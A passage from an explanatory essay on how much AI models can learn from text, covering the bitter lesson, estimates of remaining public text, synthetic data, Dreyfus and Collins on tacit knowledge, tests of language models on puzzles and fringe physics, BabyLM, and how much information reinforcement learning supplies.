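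Still, the fields in Sutton's essay (chess, go, speech and vision) all have either exact rules or plentiful recordings. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, made this objection soon afterwards in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He agreed that learning wins when there is enough data, but argued that human knowledge has to fill the gaps otherwise. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that Sutton's insight "keeps winning" and asked which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for it to apply. Translation does because people have translated millions of documents, but running one paper machine may not if the only records are a few hundred repair notes.

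People also still put knowledge into language models by choosing their training data. DeepSeek's developers, for example, favoured scientific papers and technical reports and filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk. This is a kind of teaching, but it takes very little effort, because someone can decide that a model should process more papers on metallurgy without understanding the papers.

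Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use enormous computing power, but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. In his view, they learn to mimic what people say and get no correction from the world when they are wrong. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. In his 2019 essay, Sutton had called for "agents that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

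Part of this criticism was already out of date when he made it. Developers had begun to train language models by reinforcement learning as well, scoring their attempts at mathematics and programming problems, so the models were getting some correction that did not come from imitating people. But a person can accept Sutton's lesson and still think that models can learn only so much from text.

### How much text is left

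AI developers may run out of public text to train on. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most widely used estimate of the stock of usable public text written by people. It puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80% chance that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Co-author Tamay Besiroglu told PBS that this was "a serious bottleneck", because developers had improved models mainly by making them larger and could not do that efficiently without more data.

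The group's earlier forecast, made in 2022, was more pessimistic. They counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Two findings changed their minds. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than collections of books and papers, which multiplied the stock by five. Models could also go through the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Manacá-1B's developers relied on this when they trained it for about two passes over 20 billion tokens. *Manacá-1B* cites evidence that repeated text is nearly as good as new for up to about four passes.

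The figure of 300 trillion therefore counts much of the text more than once. Dividing it by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. DeepSeek's collection of over 32 trillion tokens would be between a fifth and a half of that if it were all public human writing. Training on the same text again would not make up for a lack of new text indefinitely because, as Silicon Canals points out, repetition adds no new human observations.

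Language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 would grow to 300 trillion by early 2028. DeepSeek's own training text has grown more slowly, from 14.8 trillion tokens at the end of 2024, and at that pace would reach 300 trillion around 2030. Both dates fall within the forecast. Data Stewards noted that the 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, repeated that forecast.

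Villalobos and colleagues calculate that progress could continue after that point if developers trained ever larger models on the same text. The gains could equal those from as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. They also expect companies to put far more money and effort into finding other data once text becomes scarce.

People would still have more to tell even if text ran short. On the measure used for the engineer, 300 trillion tokens is about what 320,000 people could say if they talked throughout their careers. That is roughly the workforce of one large city, and the world has more than three billion workers. Most of what they could say would repeat what others had said, but a good deal would be new.

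### Text that models write

Developers can also get models to write new training text, known as synthetic data. A model can restate facts it has already processed, translate them or work out their consequences, but it cannot accurately describe a pump it has never processed anything about, except by luck. In some fields, a computer can check what the model writes. Suppose that a model writes eight programs, that only one works, and that each is equally likely to be the working one. A test that identifies the working program supplies three bits of information that the model did not have. Training on that program makes the model more likely to write working programs.

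This is probably why synthetic data succeeded first in programming and mathematics. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as these. The software company JetBrains used it to train Mellum2, a model intended largely for programming. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists generated summaries of code, translations between programming languages, tests and code reviews among the training data, and concludes that such material usefully supplements code from public repositories, especially for smaller models.

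Generated text that nobody has checked is riskier. A model's output tends to over-represent common phrases and typical cases, so if developers train a second model on it, and a third on the output of the second, the rare cases gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. DeepSeek's developers gave this as their reason for filtering automatically generated pages out of their web data, while Mellum2's developers added generated text to theirs. The two policies are compatible because developers who generate text can choose what to ask for and discard the failures, whereas a generated page from the web may be unchecked.

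Most practical knowledge is hard to check. A computer can test a program in a second by running it, but someone has to inspect a bearing or wait a week to find out whether it will fail next week. Existing records would often be more useful than generated ones, but many of them are private. Villalobos and colleagues left private writing out of their estimate, partly because they thought legal problems would keep developers from using instant messages on a large scale, and partly because competing companies hold different parts of the data. A paper mill's repair log poses fewer problems, since the mill owns it and can give it to any AI company it chooses.

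## The view that some knowledge comes only from having a body or belonging to a group

Some critics of AI think a machine could not learn to do the mill engineer's job well from her 40 years of talk or from the mill's repair log. They argue that some knowledge comes only from having a body or belonging to a group, and that no amount of words can supply it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such knowledge requires a body, while Harry Collins, partly in argument with Dreyfus, held that it requires belonging to a group.

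### Dreyfus and the skilled body

Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that people start with a rough expectation of the whole, which affects what the details mean, rather than building up what they perceive from neutral details. In one of his examples, someone who reaches for a glass of water and picks up milk by mistake tastes neither at first, only something disorienting. Similarly, a hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. The computer programs of the time had to start with exactly specified details and build up to the whole.

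Dreyfus thought these expectations belonged to the body. To feel that a cloth is silk, for example, a person has to know how to move a hand across it. Learner drivers follow rules slowly and awkwardly until control passes to the body. In his view they have then acquired something more flexible than memorised rules that they follow unconsciously. Such a skill also carries over from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance. He suggested that these skills begin with something like waving an arm at random, touching an object and wanting to do it again, which requires no geometry.

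Dreyfus's main test case was speech. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different vowels or consonants depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. Machines of the time could reliably distinguish only between 20 and 100 sound patterns. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation from anyone, and he thought the missing ability was bodily. Phones now take dictation from almost anyone, using neural networks trained on recorded speech. These networks use the surrounding words to work out an unclear sound, so Dreyfus was right that context matters but wrong that a machine needs a body to use it. Schuering and Schmid point out in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that similar methods have reached human level on image and text tasks. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*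 (1968) that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that there was none.

Most of Dreyfus's argument was about rules, however, and he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like a person's. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that common sense might consist of knowing what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how each usually behaves without learning any theory of them, and there may be no theory to write down. The brothers thought that neural networks, which had been out of favour for years, were worth trying again. Their argument therefore explains well why Cyc struggled, but gives little reason to expect language models to fail. The remaining objection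 is the claim in *Mind Over Machine* (1986) that human-like intelligence would require a body and an upbringing more or less like ours. That is still plausible for physical skills such as tightening a bolt by feel, though robots also have bodies.

### Why some skills resist rules

Dreyfus described skills that people cannot reduce to rules. Cheng attributes this to the way the details of a skill interact, whereas the usual explanation is that an expert knows too many details to write down. Cook Ding, the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic some 2,300 years old, is an example. His best wrist angle depends on factors including the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres, the force of the cut, the thickness and wear of the blade, and the build of the ox.

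Suppose that a knowledge engineer sorts each of those six quantities into ten levels. If each one affected the wrist angle separately, 60 rules would be enough. If the effect of each depends on all the others, every combination needs its own rule:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000 rules.

Jackson estimates that interviews with experts produce at most five rules a day. At that rate, collecting the rules would take about 800 years of work. They would still be approximate, since ten levels are probably too few for a delicate cut.

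A neural network calculates the wrist angle from all six quantities together, so it does not need a rule for each combination. Small changes in the quantities usually change the result only slightly, so when training adjusts the weights after one cut, it also changes the network's predictions for similar cuts. With enough varied examples, the network can handle new combinations that are not too different from those it has encountered. Cheng compares this to an apprentice who practises while the master says "wrong" or "yes", and who one day gets it right without being able to explain how. A machine can therefore learn the skill despite the interactions that make it so hard to write down, provided that it can practise or that someone has recorded the right quantities.

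Cheng goes further and says that writing down such a skill is impossible in principle. This seems wrong, because a neural network on a digital computer is a finite list of numbers and arithmetical steps, which somebody could print out. Nobody could learn butchery from the printout, but only because it would be too long and require too much arithmetic, which is much the same explanation as the one Cheng rejects. The better conclusion is that skills with many interacting quantities rarely have rules short enough for people to use.

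### Collins and the social group

Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, complains that Dreyfus's account of skill applies to rabbits as well as to people. Engineers have already built machines that balance on bicycles. Collins says people could even do it by following instructions if they rode on an asteroid with gravity so weak that the bicycle fell slowly. Riding in traffic is different because it takes collective tacit knowledge.

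Collins distinguishes actions that anyone can reproduce by copying the movements from actions that nobody can reproduce that way. Dialling a telephone number takes the same movements every time, but someone who greeted everyone in exactly the same way would soon seem to be joking or being rude. The same movement can also have different meanings. A signature can pay a bill, finish a love letter or surrender a country, and only a person who understands the society knows what a movement will mean there.

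Collins, a sociologist, thinks people gain this understanding mainly through language and need surprisingly little of a body to do so. In tests based on conversation alone, judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The colour-blind people had spent their lives hearing others talk about colour. After decades among physicists who study gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), Collins himself passed as one of them when other physicists questioned him.

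In the Turing test, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Collins (2008) concluded in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* that no machine would pass a well-designed version without being embedded "in lived social life". One test he suggested was to edit the sentence "My spell-checker will correct weerd processor but won't correct world processor." A human editor who had followed the argument would leave both mistakes alone, because they are deliberate.

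Language models can now usually tell a deliberate mistake from an accidental one, although they learned from text rather than by growing up in a society. People still dispute whether they have passed the Turing test, as Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?*. The models' fluency supports Collins's view, against Dreyfus, that language depends little on an individual's body. But it also suggests that a machine can learn many social conventions from writing, without taking part in society. Collins now accepts that neural networks come much closer to being part of society than earlier AI did, and his recent work concentrates on knowledge that has not yet reached print.

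### How physicists dismissed a paper

Some years ago Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists an article attacking the standard design of their detectors. The author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called the article "professionally done". They all chose to ignore it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in April, list eight kinds of reason:

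1. The physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was off, in ways they could not fully specify.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across the article or anything similar by the same author.
6. The author had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the article relied on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
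8. It was a typical crank attack on relativity, and physicists considered that argument long over.

Collins himself gave the reason about training, and the physicists gave the others. He and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. New ideas also start in these conversations, and people write them down properly only after experts have argued over them. A language model learns from what people have written, so it should be reliable on settled questions and unreliable where knowledge is still forming. On the settled question of whether vaccines cause autism, for example, every model in the researchers' panel correctly answered no.

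Collins and Thorne admit that a model might ignore fringe articles simply because mainstream physicists seldom write about them. But a model that trusted only what was common in print would also reject every radical new idea. Physicists try not to do that, and one of those who ignored the article mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Physicists had listened to Joe Weber, a colleague they respected, when he claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

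The list does not support the argument as well as it might. A computer can look up how obscure a journal is, what else an author has published and who cites whom. It may not be able to judge how much each of these should count, or whether an odd article is worth an hour of somebody's time. Collins and Thorne report no test in which a language model judged the article, so they have not shown that one would misjudge it.

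A related experiment is reassuring about unaltered models. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about popular fringe topics, such as whether the best way of packing spheres explains the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists scored its answers about the constant between 6 and 10 out of 10. The researchers then gave the model ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The scores fell almost to zero. This shows how easily someone could set up a misleading chatbot, but not that the model was unable to tell fringe from mainstream physics, because the researchers had told it not to compare the two.

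Models did worse when Collins and colleagues asked a panel of them to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. The story involved a neutron star, the dense remnant of a dead star, with ten times the mass of the sun. Only one or two of the models noticed that this exceeds the limit of about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the neutron star's partner, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses, would produce a signal too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. The mass limit is standard textbook material, so a lack of access to spoken discussion does not explain why most models missed it. They probably missed it because the request presented the discovery as a fact and asked only for a write-up.

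### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested their view with a version of the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because the probability that the car is in A is 1/3 and the probability that it is in B is 2/3.

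In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. So in late April 2025 they tried a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the game. Survivors might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car they cannot refuel. A contestant who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one, rather than switch to box B, which has a 1/3 chance.

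The researchers put the question to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised switching to B, and none considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Claude mentioned "limited resources" but concluded that the mathematics was the same. The researchers then explained the ordinary puzzle to a group of people and asked them the new one. Of the 14 replies, they discarded two that had no explanation and two from people who disputed the original solution. The remaining ten people all raised the possibility that a goat would be more valuable. Six advised keeping box A, although two of them had the odds wrong, and another chose the open box, where the goat was certain.

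The gap is large even if the four discarded replies count as failures. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the people had just heard the ordinary puzzle explained and had good reason to look for what was different about the new one. The 20 models were also not independent, since OpenAI made six of them and Google made four. They were a year old when the article appeared, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

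A bigger problem with the inference is that the models did not lack any tacit knowledge. Plenty of books mention that goats give milk and cars need fuel, but the models failed to apply these facts to the puzzle. Collins and Thorne themselves suggest another possible explanation, which they call overshadowing. People have written so much about a familiar puzzle that the model gives the familiar answer and neglects a changed detail. When someone told GPT-4o about a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment, it gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive a day later. If overshadowing also explains the failure on the apocalypse puzzle, the models were trained on too much writing about the usual game, and recordings of spoken conversation might not have helped. The failure looks more like the one Dreyfus worried about, which is failing to see which details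 matter in a situation.

Collins and Thorne predict that models will handle their puzzle within a year or two, because people will have discussed it by then. That makes their claim hard to refute with the same puzzle. If a model fails, the result supports them, but a model that succeeds may have read the answer, or someone may have put it in by hand, and outsiders can seldom check whether either happened.

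A better test would be for researchers to write new puzzles each year, keep them private and try them on successive models. If later models did better on puzzles nobody had discussed, the improvement would have to come from the models. Collins has already tried one new puzzle informally. He told ChatGPT that the doors were opaque but that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and it solved the puzzle perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is only one case, and earlier discussion of the glass doors may have helped, but it counts against the idea that models succeed only after people have written about the problem.

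### Whether recorded talk would be enough

If scientists learn what to ignore by talking to each other, one remedy is to let models learn from their conversations. Collins and Thorne agree that this could work, but they consider it dangerous. A group of experts controls who takes part in its discussions, whereas a model that learned from everybody's conversations would learn from cranks as well as physicists. This is a good reason not to collect conversations indiscriminately, but a research group could record only its own meetings.

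They also imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn as Collins did over 45 years. They expect it would still lack the physicists' general training, as Collins does. But much of that training consists of textbooks, lectures and set problems, which are far easier to obtain than private conversations.

Transcripts don't give a model a chance to join in. Collins pointed out in 2008 that individuals may propose a new word or mannerism, but the group decides whether it survives. A model that learns from transcripts can learn how other people's suggestions fared, but nobody has corrected any of its own. Collins spent his years among the physicists asking questions as well as listening. If transcripts nevertheless proved to be enough, the physicists' knowledge would be what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, not collective, and models would have lacked it only because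 nobody had recorded it.

### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge, but she uses the term in a different sense. She takes it from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described something between storing an explicit rule and merely behaving as if one had it. A network that always gives the right answer may have learned a general fact or memorised each sentence separately.

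Her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights. It answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and also to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and it answers "Berlin" to similar sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. By Davies's definition, the network tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is if it meets three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: what goes in and what comes out have meanings. Here the sentences are about the tower, and "Paris" refers to a city.
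- *Causal systematicity*: a single mechanism inside the network leads to "Paris" for every sentence about where the tower is. A network with a separate route for each sentence fails this condition.
- *Syntactic structure*: the network represents all these sentences in a way that has something in common, and this common feature sets off the mechanism. Despite the name, the condition has nothing to do with grammar.

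Davies doubted that neural networks of this kind could meet the condition of syntactic structure. A network may represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no feature is exactly the same in both. Budding replies that a close resemblance is enough. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists, so sentences about the same thing can activate the same mechanism.

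Researchers can test for a common mechanism by changing it. If a single mechanism handles the Eiffel Tower's location, altering it should change every answer about where the tower is, rather than only one, as in a network that had memorised its sentences. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022 on several models, including an early language model called GPT-J. They disrupted the signals inside a model until it gave wrong answers, then restored them a few at a time to find which ones brought the right answer back. They could then make a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome by altering weights at the place they had found. Most answers to reworded questions changed to match, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Other researchers later found that edits in different places worked about as well, so the method may not show where a model stores a fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

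Guidebooks give the location of the Eiffel Tower, so that knowledge is not tacit in Collins's sense, which depends on whether people have put the knowledge into words and how newcomers acquire it. Davies's definition is about how a system holds what it knows. A model could therefore hold a guidebook fact tacitly in Davies's sense, as Budding argues, and still lack the judgement of a gravitational-wave physicist, as Collins argues.

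Her approach could still help to test his claim. If researchers found a mechanism that led a language model to reject many different fringe papers, and altering it made the model accept them, the model would have a general way of recognising fringe physics, learned without joining the community of physicists. To match physicists' judgement, it would also have to agree with them about new papers, including the occasional strange one that deserves serious consideration.

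## How much a learner gains from each bit

The mill engineer speaks at about 13 bits per second, and DeepSeek's computers took in text over a million times faster. Neither rate determines how much the listener or the model improves. Researchers call a learner's improvement per unit of data its sample efficiency, which depends heavily on what the learner already knows.

### Ten bits or three thousand

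Suppose that the mill has a manual of 1,024 repair procedures and that one mechanic knows them all by heart. The engineer can tell him what to do by giving a number. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the number carries 10 bits if every procedure is equally likely, and she can say it in about a second. An apprentice who has never opened the manual hears the same number and can do nothing with it. If a typical procedure runs to 600 words, she has to give him:

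600 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 3,000 bits.

That takes almost four minutes and 300 times as much information for the same repair. The mechanic had to learn the manual first, and it would take about 65 hours to read out at her speed, but he only has to learn it once. Her messages can be even shorter if some jobs are more common than others. If half of all repairs concern the sticking pump, one bit is enough to ask for that procedure.

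*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes ordinary words in much the same way, as indexes into a codebook, a table of meanings that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. People also add to the codebook as they talk. In one experiment, pairs of people repeatedly described the same abstract figures to each other, and a long description of one figure as a skater with both arms stretched out shrank to "the ice skater".

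An index can only identify something already in the table. The engineer would have to describe a new procedure, but if it resembled an old one, she could say "number 437, but drain the pump first". That takes 10 bits for the number and about 25 for the rest. Someone who knows a lot can therefore also learn many new things from few bits.

The danger is that the two tables may differ. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. A mechanic who had memorised an old edition of the manual might do the wrong repair without realising it.

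### Learning from a child's share of words

By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. Xie and Alanwar estimate that this is 1,000 to 100,000 times less than a large language model takes in. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is between 66,000 and 880,000 times a young adult's intake.

These ratios compare models with people unfairly, because V4-Pro was learning far more than one language, and no 20-year-old has studied all the subjects in its text. A fairer test is to give a model only as many words as a child gets and see whether it learns what children learn.

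Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules, which generally allow ten passes over the text. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to young children, film subtitles and children's stories.

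The models learn grammar well. One test, BLiMP, uses sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. In May 2026 the best score for English on the new leaderboard was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

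These models learn much less about the world than about grammar. The EWoK test covers everyday knowledge, such as which side of a person an object is on after the person turns round. Guessing scores 50%, and most of the 2025 entries did little better. One model in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), trained on 10 million words, scored 69.6% on grammar and 50.4% on world knowledge.

Text with about as many words as a child encounters therefore seems nearly enough for a model to learn grammar, but not common sense. Large models probably use much of their extra text to learn facts about the world, which children can also learn by seeing and handling things.

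Children may also start out better equipped to learn from few examples. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) cites an experiment in which seven-month-old babies heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA and recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Standard language models need far more examples to do this. Brasoveanu and colleagues redesigned their network to handle relations between words separately from the words themselves, which improved its grammar more than a change to the training method did. One of their models also had the highest world-knowledge score in the 100-million-word category when they wrote.

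*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with so little data, a model's built-in biases dominate what it learns. A child inherits such biases. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome could contribute at most 6 × 10⁹ bits to the design of the brain. That is a generous upper limit, but it is three times the information in 400 million words, and counts of what children hear don't include it.

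### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2024 that children only seem to learn from little data because people forget to count what they see. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second:

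16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model of the time had processed about 10¹³ tokens. LeCun counted each token as two bytes, so the child had received 50 times as much data as the model. He concluded that AI would not reach human level by training on text alone, and would have to learn from something like video. By the same method, DeepSeek's text comes to 6.6 × 10¹³ bytes, which reduces the ratio to about 17.

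LeCun's rate for the eye is on the high side. He assumed that an optic nerve carries 80 million bits per second all day, while Zheng and Meister put the maximum at about 100 million, under unusually strong stimulation. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate of 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pigs. At that rate, the child would have received only about twice as much data as V4-Pro.

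Zheng and Meister have a more serious objection, which is that the brain keeps hardly any of this. They illustrate it with experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical black and white stripes. Natural scenes contain edges at every angle, across a range of 180 degrees. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw edges up to perhaps 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees. Their brains partly rewired themselves to suit. Even if the rewiring matched the new surroundings perfectly, Zheng and Meister calculate that a kitten gained only:

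log₂(180 / 40) ≈ 2 bits.

The number is so small because stripes look much the same in every part of the scene. One adjustment works for the whole field of view, so the brain doesn't need to learn about each part separately. Zheng and Meister think a person takes in about 10 bits per second at best. At that rate, a four-year-old would have acquired under 6 × 10⁸ bits, or about 70 megabytes. LeCun's figure is 16 million times as large. Someone who learned at that rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

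The kitten calculation measures only how much narrower the range of angles became. Recording the middle and width of the range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits, which is still almost nothing. Going from stripes to everything a child learns by seeing is a bigger step. Zheng and Meister show that a few bits can also describe the typical colours and the mix of coarse and fine detail in natural scenes, but knowing what happens to a dropped cup, or what a grandmother's face looks like, is a different kind of knowledge. Zheng and Meister accept that people might learn unconsciously in some way that escapes the 10-bit limit, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed how.

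A child may have to see a great deal even if it keeps very little. It might watch hundreds of things fall before learning a rule that fits in one sentence. LeCun likewise thought it useful that most of each video frame repeats the one before, because a system can learn by predicting one part of what it sees from another. His figure therefore better measures how much a child has had the chance to learn from, while Zheng and Meister's better measures how much it could consciously take in. Both leave out what the child inherits and its ability to choose where to look and which objects to handle.

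People can learn a surprising amount from words about how things look. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people blind from birth agree with sighted people on most points about what animals look like, though much less on colour. However, blind people can also learn by touch, which a language model can't do.

Pictures have not yet helped the small models either. Choshen and colleagues note that no BabyLM entry trained on captioned pictures has beaten the organisers' own picture-trained models. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's first four years of moving about and picking things up.

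### What a model keeps

A model cannot keep everything it processes. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can hold by training it on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers increased the amount of data until the amount memorised stopped rising, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

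At 3.6 bits each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights could hold 5.8 × 10¹² bits. This is about 4% of the information in its training text, but nearly 200 times as much as Zheng and Meister think a person could acquire in a century.

The estimate for V4-Pro is rough, because the largest network that Morris and colleagues trained had about a thousandth as many weights. The limit also depends on the method. Earlier research using made-up facts found about 2 bits per weight, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. At 0.8 bits per weight, V4-Pro could hold about 1% of its text.

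A model can benefit from running out of capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised particular passages until they were full, then began to rely more on general patterns. A network that has learned to do arithmetic, for example, does not need to store the value of 2¹⁰⁰. One rule can replace thousands of stored answers, so a bit used to store the rule is far more useful than a bit used to store one answer. But a model still has to memorise or look up facts that no general rule would reveal, such as that a particular mill's pump sticks in damp weather.

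### Nine hundred comparisons

A learner may need very little information from a person if it can get the rest by practising. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without giving it a demonstration or a description. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and a second network, which controlled the robot, learned by trial and error to make movements that the first rated highly.

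The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Each carries at most one bit, so the robot received no more than about 900 bits of human guidance. The mill engineer conveys that much information in 70 seconds of talk, but a 70-second speech probably could not teach a robot to do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to score the flips, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. People can often recognise a skilful movement that they cannot define, and comparisons let them pass on some of that tacit knowledge.

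The robot learned more than the 900 bits contained. It practised for about 70 hours of simulated time and learned from the simulator how its leg moved and what made it fall over, so the person only had to tell it what to aim for.

Language models can learn a task from even less, because they have already learned a lot from text. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large model could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. Someone at the mill could type in three short repair notes, each followed by the name of the department that dealt with it, and then a fourth note on its own. The first three notes would carry perhaps 200 bits, and the model would probably reply to the fourth with a department.

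Small models can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. The BabyLM organisers hoped to test entries this way, but gave up because the models had processed too little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism that models need for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A user needs to supply only a few examples because the model's developers have already supplied billions of tokens.

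### One bit for a long attempt

The reinforcement learning that improves models at mathematics and programming supplies remarkably little information. Suppose that a model writes 10,000 tokens while working on a problem, and a program then marks the answer right or wrong. The mark carries at most one bit. Ordinary text of the same length would carry about 40,000 bits, at one bit per character. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average information in the mark is:

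p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

This is one bit when p is one half, but only 0.08 bits when the model solves one problem in a hundred, because another failure is then expected. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is about how such a method can work at all, given that a token takes about as much computing in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

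In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues tested how much a model has to change to absorb so little information. LoRA is a method that leaves a model's weights, which are stored in large tables, unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest version of LoRA learns one number for each row and one for each column, or 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The change to each entry is its row's number multiplied by its column's number.

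The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the marks supplied:

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

The smallest add-on had about 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to hold 320,000 bits, and it worked as well as training all 8 billion weights. When the researchers instead trained models to reproduce large collections of text, small add-ons ran out of room and learned more slowly. We would expect this if text supplies far more information than marks do.

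The figure of one bit is an assumption that the experiment does not confirm. If an add-on can hold 3.6 bits per number, as whole networks seem to, this one had room for more than 30 bits from every attempt. The result therefore shows that the model absorbed little, but not the exact amount.

On the same assumption, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. The mill engineer could say that much in about three working weeks. Such a small amount can make a large difference because the model has already learned a great deal of mathematics from text. It sometimes solves a problem with a good method and sometimes fails with a bad one, and the marks make the good method more likely, rather as a number picks out a procedure in the mill's manual. Researchers have found that larger models, which have more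 to draw on, need smaller changes to reach 95% of their best score.

A mark does not show where an attempt went wrong. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary training on examples, where every error relates to one particular decision. Developers can recover some of the missing detail by scoring each step separately or by using written comments. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) warns that reducing a detailed critique to one score can throw away useful information.

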